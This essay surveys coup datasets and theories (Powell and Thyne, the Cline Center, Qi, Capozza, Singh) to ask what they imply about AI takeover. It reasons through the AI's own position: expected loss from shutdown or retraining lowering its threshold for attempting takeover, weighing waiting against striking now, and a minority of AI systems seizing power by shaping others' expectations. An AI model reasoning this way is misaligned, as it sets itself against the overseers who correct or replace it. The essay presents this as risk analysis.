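# What the history of coups and other power seizures implies about AI takeover

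## What counts as a seizure of power, and why AI researchers study it

A seizure of power occurs when a person or group takes control of a state without being entitled to it under that state's laws. Armies, cabinet ministers, rebel movements, foreign invaders, and elected presidents who refused to leave office have all seized power. The best-studied form is the coup d'état, in which officers or officials remove the head of the government they serve, usually with little or no bloodshed. Political scientists keep lists of several hundred coup attempts since the Second World War and use them to study why some succeed and others fail.

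Researchers who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have also started to study the history of coups and other power seizures, to learn how hard it would be for an AI system to take power. No AI system has ever taken over a country, so much of the writing on the subject argues from first principles about what a very intelligent agent could do. History adds evidence of what happened when people with limited means tried to take a state from others who wanted to keep it.

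That evidence is easy to misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers Chile's coup of September 11, 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 percent, and he could do little once the armed forces turned on him. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an AI agent might one day organize something similar remotely. That may be possible, but Chile is a single successful case, selected from a record in which about half of all attempts fail, so it cannot show how hard seizing power is.

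### The ability and the wish

An AI system could have the ability to seize power without the desire to, or the reverse. Arguments about AI risk depend on both, and the history of coups is mostly evidence about ability.

Discussions of whether an AI would want power usually start with a definition from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. Power here means whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money, computing capacity and social influence. As an example that falls outside the definition, Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns its designers want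 it to supply. People may suffer badly, but the system has not sought power, because it has not tried to grab extra computers or to stop its operators from taking it off the job.

An AI can meet that definition without being competent. Carlsmith treats competence as a separate property, "advanced capability", which a system has if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power when done at a high level, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith admits the standard is imprecise, partly because the skills that bring power change as society does. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) makes the same separation and divides the argument into steps, any of which could fail while the others hold: some systems become capable enough, some of those have goals that conflict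 with human ones, some of those seek power, and their power-seeking disempowers humans.

Coups can inform the last link, power-seeking capability, which is the ability to gain and keep power against opposition. The outcome of a colonel's plot is some evidence about this capability, though his reasons for plotting reveal very little about the goals a trained neural network will have.

An agent that calculates will consider its chances of success before it tries to seize power. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has about even odds of getting away with it, and success would mean life on the run under a new name. Whether theft is rational for her depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how well she likes her present job, and how much she fears getting caught. The better her odds,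 the less that fear matters. For an AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes, it would hardly matter at all, and a mild preference for having the power might be enough. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith includes the chance of success in the definition of an attempt. An AI is trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and it considers the chance of success realistic. Evidence that seizures are hard is therefore also an indirect reason to expect fewer attempts.

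### Whose seizure it is

An AI takeover is a seizure of power by AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world that they fully control. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction and classifies a human's use of AI to gain power as misuse.

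The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. An AI that faithfully does what its owner wants is unlikely to seize power for itself, but it is exactly what an owner who wanted to take over the state would order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, therefore treats the danger of a coup as present whether or not developers learn to align their systems, and names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one. The two dangers can also combine. A would-be ruler might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, hold power for a while, and then lose it to them.

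### The five parts of a coup

Historians and journalists use "coup" loosely, and for a long time political scientists did too. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) compared 14 earlier studies and found that they disagreed about who could stage a coup and by what means. Under the paper's own definition, now a common standard, a coup attempt is an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

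Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if it targets the chief executive. They therefore exclude what happened in South Vietnam in December 1964, when military leaders dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders but left President Phan Khac Suu in office. They also exclude the military pressure that forced out Argentine president Arturo Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, and a mutiny by Nepalese police against their officers over bad rations.

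The perpetrators of a coup must come from within the state, but they need not be soldiers. Some earlier scholars counted only attempts by the armed forces, while others counted attempts by almost any organized faction, which includes civil wars and revolutions. Powell and Thyne's definition falls between these and covers military and security personnel plus civilian members of the government.

A coup must be illegal, which distinguishes it from political pressure. During mass protests in 2008, for example, Thailand's General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. This was not a coup because it was lawful. A coup does not have to involve violence or deaths.

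The openness requirement excludes conspiracies that never led to an open attempt. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can now tell whether they would have acted. Governments also invent plots to justify crackdowns. Powell and Thyne therefore require a visible move to claim power, and they disregard attempts that surface only as accusations at a later trial. As a result, their count of failures omits conspiracies that the police break up before any open move. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, instead records conspiracies as a separate category, which makes up 281 of its 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026.

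Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This excludes the plot of August 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days and which few people would call a success. They admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check it. Another test is whether the plotters installed a government of their choosing, but this assumes they wanted one. After Mauritania's 2005 coup, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from running.

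The bar for success in the coup data is also very low compared with what AI researchers have in mind. A junta that holds one capital for eight days and then falls counts as a success. The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and an AI that only matched the junta would fall far short of that.

### Neighbors of the coup

Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists against these tests and rejected almost two thirds. For 171, they found no evidence that anything had happened. Many of the other rejected cases were real or attempted seizures of power, but not coups.

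| Event | Who acts | Example | Alleged coups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgency | Armed rebels outside the state | El Salvador, 1981: the FMLN rebels' first major offensive | 153 |
| Self-coup | The leader already in office | Syria, 1962: Premier Khaled el-Azm dissolves parliament and rules by decree | 52 |
| Popular protest or revolution | Crowds | South Korea, 1960: student protests lead to President Rhee's resignation | 43 |
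| Assassination from outside the government | A killer with no conspiracy inside the state | Rwanda, 1994: the killing of President Habyarimana | 25 |
| Foreign conquest or mercenary attack | Another country's forces, or hired ones | Uganda, 1979: the Tanzanian army drives out Idi Amin | 18 |

In a self-coup, a sitting leader acts illegally to escape the limits on the office or to stay in it. Because nobody unseats the executive, a self-coup is not a coup by the definition above, even when it results in a dictatorship. In executive aggrandizement, a term from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, an elected leader gradually weakens the courts, the legislature or the press. The measures are often individually legal, and there may be no single day on which power changes hands.

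These categories overlap. A coup can start a civil war, and Powell and Thyne found 38 events in a leading dataset of armed conflicts that they thought were better described as coups. Soldiers also join revolutions, and rebels appeal to soldiers. During their offensive, the Salvadoran guerrillas urged the army to defect, but no part of it did, so the table lists the offensive as an insurgency.

### Where the definition strains

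When a foreign power is involved in overthrowing a government, Powell and Thyne count it as a coup only if the foreign power was a helper and not the primary actor. They count the 1953 overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq because Iranians carried it out, although it would probably not have happened without the American Central Intelligence Agency. They do not count the 1979 overthrow in Uganda because the Tanzanian military carried it out.

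The same rule classifies AI cases fairly well. Officers who plan with an AI's help and then send their own troops to the palace have staged a coup, with the AI in roughly the CIA's position. If the AI systems overthrow the government themselves, the event looks more like the Uganda case. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how civilian officials might lose control to AI agents, uses the Powell and Thyne definition and similarly concludes that a group of AI systems can contribute to a coup, but that coordination among them cannot make an event a coup. The paper also distinguishes coups from executive aggrandizement, which it describes as probably more plausible, and from gradual disempowerment, in which human influence declines without a sudden takeover.

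Even a complete takeover of a government by AI systems would not count as a coup, because the definition assumes human perpetrators. Systems that already ran part of the army or the civil service would be much like insiders, while systems that had escaped from a company's servers would be closer to rebels or invaders. Coups alone are therefore too narrow a sample for the question about AI, and the histories of self-coups and of outsiders with small forces are also relevant.

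A narrower definition that counts only military coups would exclude Senegal in 1962, when Prime Minister Mamadou Dia led an attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. It would also exclude similar cases, in which civilians start the attempt and its success depends on the army. Successful attempts would then be overrepresented, since many civilian attempts would be counted only if soldiers joined them. Dia was also the head of government, so his attempt was close to a self-coup.

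The hardest recent case is the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the building where Congress was to certify the election he had lost. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) sets out five criteria. Someone must initiate the event, the target must have real control over national policy, the threat to its hold on power must be credible, the means must be illegal or irregular, and the effort must be organized. Two days after the attack, the center's researchers thought the evidence on two of these was ambiguous. They could not yet tell whether anyone had organized the assault in advance, or had meant to change who governed rather than disrupt a session. By January 27 they were satisfied on both and called it an attempted "dissident coup", their term for a coup by a small group of discontents who may be private citizens.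 PolitiFact reported that the center also wrote then that clear evidence of executive branch involvement would make it an attempted auto-coup as well. Testimony before the House committee that investigated the attack helped supply that evidence, and the center added the second label in December 2022.

Under the Powell and Thyne definition, the January 6 attack on the US Capitol was not a coup attempt, because the crowd came from outside the state, its target was the legislature, and the sitting chief executive stood to gain. The president's own part would be an attempted self-coup. Both classifications are defensible, but a success rate based on one dataset's definition of a coup is misleading when quoted as if it used another's.

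### What AI researchers want from the record

We can learn about AI takeover from the historical record only if it supports three inferences. The most obvious is about how hard it is to seize power. Of the 457 coup attempts on Powell and Thyne's list, 227, or about half, succeeded. But plotters tend to act when they expect to win, so there is a selection effect: the observed attempts are not a random sample of all the seizures people might have tried.

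Several scholars think a coup is more often a coordination game than a contest that the larger force wins. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to do. A battalion commander who believes the coup will succeed has good reason to join it, whatever he thinks of the plotters. Much then depends on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on. An AI that was good at shaping what officers expect of one another might therefore need few weapons.

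The last inference is about what stops a seizure. Governments that fear their own armies practice coup-proofing, which means any measure that makes a coup less likely to happen or to succeed. One such measure is counterbalancing, in which the ruler keeps other armed forces, outside the regular army's command, that could oppose it. These measures work on soldiers, who can refuse an order or change sides. Anyone who wants to use them against AI has to work out who or what could refuse in the soldiers' place.

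## How often attempts succeed, and what the rate hides

Powell and Thyne found that 49.7 percent of 457 coup attempts succeeded. To build their list, they merged 14 earlier ones, which gave them 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. After they matched many incomplete entries to dated ones, 1,259 alleged coups remained. For 377 of these, at least two of the earlier lists agreed on the exact date and the outcome. They searched newspapers and other records for the rest and could confirm only 73. They then searched press coverage up to 2010 and added seven coups that none of the earlier lists contained.

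The success rate depends on which cases are excluded, including 167 alleged coups, mostly plots and rumors, that never became open attempts. Counting all 167 as failures would lower the rate to 36 percent.

Success rates differ little among regions with many coup attempts. Plotters succeeded in 51.5 percent of 169 attempts in Africa, 48.3 percent of 145 in the Americas, 45.8 percent of 72 in the Middle East and 55.9 percent of 59 in Asia. Europe had only 12 attempts, of which four succeeded. Rates vary much more between individual countries. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi, 2024) tabulates a later version of the same data, running to 2023, in which plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and 8 of 12 in Syria, but failed in all 13 in Venezuela.

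Qi counts 491 coup attempts worldwide, of which 245, or 49.9 percent, succeeded. NoonPost, a news site that draws on the same database, gives 492 attempts. On August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne added a failed attempt in Niger to their data and announced "substantial revisions" in the coming weeks, so these totals will change. The most recent coups have barely changed the rate. ADF Magazine lists successful coups in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar in late 2025, and failed attempts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024 and Benin in 2025. Adding these four and the Niger attempt to Qi's count gives 247 successes in 496 attempts, or 49.8 percent.

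### Failures are harder to find than successes

The Cline Center's registry is broader, since it also includes coups initiated by rebels and other outsiders. Version 2.2.2, from February 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 open attempts that failed, and 281 conspiracies. Plotters therefore succeeded in 54 percent of open attempts. The rate falls to 41 percent if the conspiracies also count as failures.

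Both rates have fallen as the researchers have looked harder. Cline Center figures for version 2.1.3, which ran to the end of 2023, allow a comparison:

| | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Conspiracies | Success rate, open attempts | Success rate, plots included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1.3 | 443 | 352 | 205 | 56% | 44% |
| Version 2.2.2 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 54% | 41% |
| Net change | +29 | +56 | +76 | 34% | 18% |

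Only 18 percent of the net additions were successes, which is what we should expect if most successes were already on the lists. People notice when a president is removed from office, but a failed mutiny in a country with few foreign reporters may leave almost no trace. Most of the new entries were older events rather than recent coups. According to the Cline Center's version history, 66 came from cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from another dataset, Colpus.

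Powell and Thyne also worried about this bias, because the *New York Times* supplied 77 percent of the sources they cite. They checked whether the alleged coups they could not verify clustered in particular regions or decades, and found no statistically significant pattern. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test could not cover attempts that no earlier scholar had listed, and those are the most likely to distort the success rate.

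Counting undiscovered plots would lower the rate further, by an unknown amount. If there were one unrecorded conspiracy for each one in the Cline registry, plotters would have succeeded 33 percent of the time. With a thousand unrecorded conspiracies, they would have succeeded 22 percent of the time. Governments also invent plots, which makes the recorded rate somewhat too low. The line between a plot and an attempt is a matter of judgment too. The Cline researchers first coded the events of December 2022 in Brazil as an attempted coup and later relabeled them a conspiracy.

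Which rate to use depends on the question. Plotters who already have troops in the streets succeed about half the time. For a conspiracy on the day it forms, the rate should also count plots that never became attempts, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate. This second rate is often the relevant one for AI. If a developer catches a system preparing to escape control and shuts it down, the case is closer to a foiled conspiracy than to a failed coup.

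### Rare attempts and short reigns

People who could have attempted a coup have rarely done so. Qi compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year) and gets a frequency of about 4 percent. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) finds coup activity in about 8 percent of countries in an average year, but the Cline data it uses also include conspiracies.

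A coup's success may not last. General Abdourahamane Tiani overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in July 2023, and the coup counted as successful after seven days. Three years later, members of his own military tried to remove him. According to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*, Tiani survived but relied on Russia's Africa Corps to suppress the plotters, and his authority is increasingly fragile.

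Tiani's trouble is typical of dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik reported in 2009 that coups removed about two thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Popular uprisings and foreign armies removed far fewer. A general who takes power with the help of other officers has shown them that a coup can succeed.

Bolivia had 11 successful coups between 1950 and 1984, an average of less than three and a half years apart. More generally, Baker and colleagues measured how many years had passed since a country's last change of regime. The average was 16.9 years where no coup took place, 11.5 where one failed and 5.7 where one succeeded. These figures fit the view that new regimes are easy targets, though part of the difference may be an artifact, since a successful coup can itself count as a regime change and restart the tally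 in the year it occurs.

Qi's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a coup leads to lasting power. Military regimes faced 110 attempts in 638 country-years, and 48.2 percent of these succeeded, so a military government had about an 8 percent chance each year of losing power to another coup. At that rate, 42 percent of them would go ten years without a successful coup. A plotter who has a 50 percent chance of winning, and who would then set up a military government, has about a 21 percent chance of founding one that avoids a successful coup for a decade. For lasting control, 21 percent is a better starting point than 50, though it ignores elections, revolts and invasions. The estimate also treats the danger as constant, when it is probably worst in the early years, and many coups lead to other kinds of government.

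### Why the rate is near one half

The selection effect arises because plotters choose when to strike, and a simple calculation, which Qi takes from earlier work on coups, shows how they might choose. Let B be what a plotter gains from a successful coup, C what the plotter loses from a failed one, and p the chance of success. On average, an attempt is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C. If doing nothing is worth zero, the plotter should act when this quantity is positive. Rearranging gives

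p > C / (B + C).

A plotter who stands to gain as much as he could lose should act if his chance of success is above 50 percent. That threshold falls to 25 percent if he could gain three times as much as he could lose, and rises to 75 percent if he could lose three times as much as he could gain.

Qi sets B and C equal because nobody can measure them: a plotter may become head of state if he succeeds, and may lose his life or his family's freedom if he fails. This assumption gives the threshold of one half that Qi wants to compare with the record, but being unable to measure B and C is a poor reason to think they are equal.

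The formula is also hard to compare with the record, because it gives the lowest chance at which a plotter will act, while the record gives an average over everyone who did. Suppose the chances open to different plotters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and everyone above 50 percent acts. The average success rate would then be 75 percent. For the average to be 50 percent, every plotter would have to act, including those with no hope. Qi notes that the observed rate falls slightly short of the threshold and suggests that some plotters are irrational, or act out of fear and care less about their odds. Overconfidence would also lower the rate. If plotters misjudge their chances, those who act will include many who guessed too high, and they will succeed less often than they expected.

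*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) offers a neater solution, in which a small core of plotters moves as soon as its chance of success justifies the risk of hanging. If a plotter's chance rises slowly from month to month, he strikes when it reaches C / (B + C), where B is what he gains by succeeding and C is what he loses by failing. Every plotter with the same stakes strikes at the same threshold, so the average success rate equals that threshold. A strong government makes plotters wait longer, perhaps forever, so it faces fewer attempts, but those that do come succeed at the usual rate.

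If this is right, the success rate measures the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, and we can't infer from it how strong the governments they attack are. Capozza uses this to explain why the rate is near one half, why it has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer, and why it is highest for the plotters with the least firepower.

I find the argument about timing more convincing than the conclusion that regimes drop out entirely.

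The timing argument requires a plotter's chances to change gradually. When an opening appears suddenly, such as a president's trip abroad, the chances may jump well past the threshold, and the success rate will then reflect the opening as well as the stakes. No one has an independent measure of B and C either, so the model could fit a success rate of one half if they are equal or one third if B is twice C.

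Venezuela is also hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. If each attempt there had an even chance of success, the probability of 13 failures in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. Venezuelan plotters may have had unusual stakes or unusually bad judgment, but it is at least as plausible that something about the country made their attempts fail.

### What statistical models can and cannot separate

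Qi tests for selection by looking at regime types. The table uses Qi's counts, and the attempt rates follow from them.

| Regime type | Share of country-years | Share of attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 46.7% | 24.8% | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Monarchy | 9.3% | 5.1% | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Dominant-party | 22.6% | 16.7% | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Personalist | 13.0% | 23.0% | 7.7 | 44.2% |
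| Other | 2.8% | 7.9% | 12.1 | 53.8% |
| Military | 5.6% | 22.4% | 17.2 | 48.2% |

Military regimes face more than seven times as many coup attempts as democracies do, yet the success rates are within a few percentage points of each other. If people launched coups without regard to their chances, we would expect them to succeed more often against weaker regimes. The rates are similar because plotters mostly wait for a good opportunity, and those in a stable democracy rarely see one.

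Qi then fits a model with two equations. The first estimates how likely a country is to have an attempt in a given year, based on its regime type, economy, level of political violence and number of past coups. The second estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed. The model also estimates the correlation between the unobserved factors in the two equations. A positive correlation would mean that the unobserved factors that make an attempt more likely also tend to make it succeed, as we would expect if people mostly try when their odds are good.

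The estimated correlation is 0.709, but its p-value is 0.445, meaning that if the true correlation were zero, estimates at least this far from zero would occur almost half the time. The estimate is uncertain partly because the model needs a variable that affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether they succeed, and the one Qi uses, the number of past coups, only weakly predicts attempts. Most of the variables in the success equation are not significant either. Qi reads this as a sign that plotters have already screened out the bad opportunities, but it could equally mean that a few hundred attempts are too few to show what determines success.

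Baker and colleagues explain the same pattern differently. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least equal to the regime's strength. Each person weighs the gain from joining a winning coup, B, against the cost of joining a losing one, C, so the plotter's formula, C / (B + C), now applies to everyone who might take part. If C is 1 and people can judge the regime's strength almost perfectly, everyone joins when that strength is below B / (1 + B) and nobody joins when it is above. Regimes of strength up to 0.5 therefore fall when B is 1, and regimes of strength up to 0.75 fall when B is 3.

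Capozza's argument implies that a bigger prize lowers the success rate, because plotters who strike as soon as their odds are good enough will settle for worse odds. In Baker and colleagues' model, a bigger prize instead raises the success rate by attracting more supporters. The coup data do not yet show which effect is larger, and the answer matters a good deal for AI, where the prize could be enormous.

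Baker and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of a coup mainly determine how often people try, while the strength of the regime mainly determines whether they succeed. When they weakened the regimes in one simulation, 27 failed coups became successes, but the number of attempts stayed at 398. However, they built this result into the model. At its first step, plotters ignore their odds and attempt a coup whenever the average benefit is positive. Capozza assumes instead that plotters watch their odds closely. The data on attempts and outcomes fit both assumptions fairly well.

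The paper treats conspiracies as small attacks and finds that none of the 198 succeeded, while 71 of 82 coups with broad popular support did. Only the second figure is informative, because the Cline Center uses its conspiracy category for plots that somebody thwarted. A small conspiracy that won would appear in the registry as a successful coup.

Selection probably makes seizing power look easier than it is. Half of attempts succeed, but those are attempts that somebody thought promising, and a randomly chosen colonel in a randomly chosen year would surely do worse. One effect works in the other direction, because a strong enough army may get its way through lawful pressure alone, and the data don't include those easy victories.

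### When doing nothing is also costly

Officers who stay in their barracks usually keep their jobs and their lives, so setting the value of inaction at zero is reasonable. In 1971, however, President Milton Obote of Uganda was trying to remove Idi Amin from his military command, and Amin overthrew Obote first. In Capozza's model, people who would rather stay neutral have a similar reason to strike early, because the winners purge the losers.

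To include this motive in the formula, let L be the expected loss from doing nothing. An attempt is now better than inaction if p × B − (1 − p) × C is greater than −L, which gives

p > (C − L) / (B + C).

An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might face a large L. If the developers discovered those goals, they would probably shut the system down or retrain it, and a retrained system would no longer pursue them. If B = C = 1, the threshold is 50 percent when L = 0, 25 percent when L = 0.5, and 10 percent when L = 0.8. Once L reaches 1, an attempt is worth making with any chance of success.

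These values are invented, but L could plausibly be close to C for an AI. A colonel may be executed if his coup fails but is safe if he does nothing. An AI that fails would presumably be shut down or retrained, and it may expect the same if it does nothing. A failed attempt would then leave it little worse off than doing nothing. A very large prize also lowers the threshold. With B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 10 percent even if L is zero.

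If AI systems are willing to attempt a takeover with a low chance of success, many attempts could fail. Suppose 100 systems have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. None would try if they required at least a 50 percent chance, but about 50 would try if they required only 10 percent. Those 50 would have an average chance of 15 percent, so seven or eight would succeed and more than 40 would fail. If they acted one at a time, independently, and nobody reacted, we would expect five or six failures before the first success. In practice people would react, and early failures could be a useful warning. But copies of the same system may reach the same conclusion at the same moment, and then the warning could come too late.

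The historical success rate of one half would be a bad forecast for takeover attempts by AI systems that expect to lose everything if they wait. That rate reflects the stakes of human plotters, most of whom could have backed out. For the same reason, such AI systems could attempt takeovers often even though coups are rare.

The main objection is that a patient AI would wait, because its chances may improve as people give it more responsibility. Acting now, with a 10 percent chance of success, would give up the possibility of a later attempt at much better odds. The formula above leaves this out because it compares acting now only with never acting.

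The calculation can also include waiting. Suppose that B = C = 1 as before, and that if the AI waits, it will either reach a later date when an attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, or be retrained first and lose 0.8. If it has an even chance of reaching that date, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.3, so acting now is better only if p is above 35 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance, waiting is worth 0.1, and the threshold rises to 55 percent, higher than the colonel's. If it has no chance, the threshold is 10 percent again.

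So the objection is correct for an AI that expects to survive undetected and grow stronger. It is weaker for one that expects its developers to replace it soon, or expects a rival system with different goals to take over first. But an AI might care little about being replaced if it thought its successor would share its goals. L would then be small, and the AI could leave the attempt to its successor.

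A period without failed AI takeovers is hard to interpret because it could mean that no AI system wants power, that none has a realistic chance of taking it, or that those with a chance expect a better one later.

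## Why a minority of soldiers can take a state

Coup plotters usually start with only a small part of the army behind them, yet about half of recorded attempts succeed. Earlier scholars wrote mostly about why coups happen and what follows them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh asks in *Seizing Power* (2014) why some coups succeed and others fail.

A coup usually involves a small faction of plotters, perhaps a few diehard loyalists, and a majority of soldiers who begin on neither side, Singh said in an interview as Turkey's coup of July 2016 was faltering (reposted as meksford's *Why Turkey’s coup failed, according to an expert*, 2016). The result depends on what this majority does. Singh considers three accounts of how these soldiers choose, which compare a coup to a battle, an election and a coordination game.

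### Three accounts of who wins

Singh argues that the two sides in a coup hold back because they belong to the same army and want to govern the same country afterward. A general who destroyed half the army in order to lead it would gain very little. Losing factions mostly surrender or flee, even when they can expect a trial for treason. Singh is objecting to the view that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skillful force should win. Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, associates that view with the strategist Edward Luttwak.

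Singh doubts that officers usually choose sides in a coup as voters do in an election, by supporting the side they agree with. If they did, the more popular side should win. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their politics had little to do with which side they took. By contrast, one historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the July 1944 plot against Hitler was the country's last ballot, in which only the generals could vote and almost all of them chose Hitler. Public opinion may also be a poor guide to whether a coup is likely. A reviewer for the political science site Good Authority once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule, but withdrew the argument after Singh replied with the example of Mali.

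Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what most other officers are doing. If so, plotters can win even if they are unpopular and have few troops, and those who are popular and have many troops aren't guaranteed to succeed.

During a coup, officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers from their own army and ending up on the losing side. Singh's interviewees were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, and many officers fear that a divided army will drag the country into civil war, as happened in Spain after the coup of July 1936 neither succeeded nor collapsed. Being on the losing side can also end an officer's career or his life. Each officer therefore has to guess which side the rest of the army will support, while his colleagues make the same guess about him. The coup succeeds if enough of them expect it to, because they then join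 it or stand aside, and it fails if they expect it to fail, because they stay with the government.

Some officers told Singh that they had supported the side that seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other. He explains in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that they thought stability mattered more than getting their own way.

### One undecided commander

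Suppose a battalion commander prefers the government to the plotters, but also wants to survive and to avoid shooting at his colleagues. The table shows how good each result would be for him, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins the coup | 6 | 0 |
| He backs the government | 2 | 10 |

A soldier's best result is to back a government that survives. His worst is to join a coup that fails, since he would probably have to fight his colleagues and then stand trial. If the plotters are going to win, he would rather have joined them than resisted.

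Let q be the probability, in his opinion, that the coup will succeed. Joining is worth 6q on average. Backing the government is worth 2q + 10(1 − q), which simplifies to 10 − 8q. He should join if

6q > 10 − 8q, or q > 10/14.

He therefore switches sides when he thinks the coup has more than a 71 percent chance of success. This threshold comes from applying the plotter's formula from the previous section, C / (B + C), to a choice between two sides. B is what he gains by joining a coup that succeeds, here 6 − 2 = 4. C is what he loses by joining one that fails, here 10 − 0 = 10.

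A commander with the opposite loyalties has the same payoffs with the two sides exchanged, so B is 10 and C is 4. He joins if he thinks the chance of success is above 29 percent. Politics therefore decides what these officers do only while the result is in real doubt. When both put the chance between 29 and 71 percent, each follows his own politics, much as he would in an election. Both join if they put it above 71 percent, and both stay with the government if they put it below 29 percent.

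Suppose the army has ten battalions. The plotters control one, a committed loyalist controls another, and the commanders of the other eight have the payoffs in the table. The coup succeeds if at least six battalions support it.

If each of the eight commanders expects the other seven to back the government, he expects the coup to have at most two battalions, even with his own. He therefore backs the government, and the coup fails with one. If each expects the other seven to join the coup, he expects it to have eight battalions without him, so he joins and it succeeds with nine. The troops, weapons and political preferences are the same in both cases, and the commanders' expectations are correct in both. The plotters win in the second case even though nine of the ten commanders wanted them to lose.

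Even when most soldiers oppose a coup, they cannot easily organize against it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that once the new rulers appear to be in charge, officers who dislike them take a risk by admitting it to one another. He thinks the same could be true of automated armed forces, where a tenth of the AI systems might be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing.

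A commander who knows that the plotters have only one battalion is still in danger if his colleagues think they have six, so he needs the plotters' weakness to be common knowledge. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh uses this point to explain why radio and television have mattered so much in coups. A national broadcast reaches many people at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it too. Twitter spreads news quickly but privately, so its users do not know who else has seen it.

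### Singh's data and the advantage of rank

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Its definitions, as quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), resemble those of Powell and Thyne. But Singh counts a coup attempt only if some part of the military, police or security forces takes part, and counts it as successful only if it brings in a substantively different government. By this test, 238 of the attempts succeeded, or 50.5 percent.

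Singh's statistical case rests on two patterns in these data. Coups succeed more often when their leaders hold higher rank, and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Singh divides attempts into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted men and junior officers up to captain lead coups from the bottom.

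*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) measures the size of the difference, with two groups instead of three. Elite officers are political insiders, such as defense ministers, chiefs of staff and members of juntas. Combat officers are everyone else in the regular forces, mostly from the middle and lower ranks. The study covers 1950 to 2017 and requires plotters to hold power for ten days.

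| Who led the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |

The overall success rate of about one half is therefore an average of two very different rates.

Singh attributes the advantage of high rank to what he calls soft power. Other officers readily believe a chief of staff who announces that the army has taken over, because he has the connections and authority to have arranged it, but if a captain announces it, they wonder why no general did. Colonels directly command the troops and tanks, yet combat officers, a group that includes most colonels, fail more than two thirds of the time, which suggests that force doesn't decide coups.

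In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) objects that high rank may simply bring more force, since a general can give orders to many colonels. Selection could also produce the gap in success rates, because a defense minister already has power to lose and may wait for better odds than a captain would. The success rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

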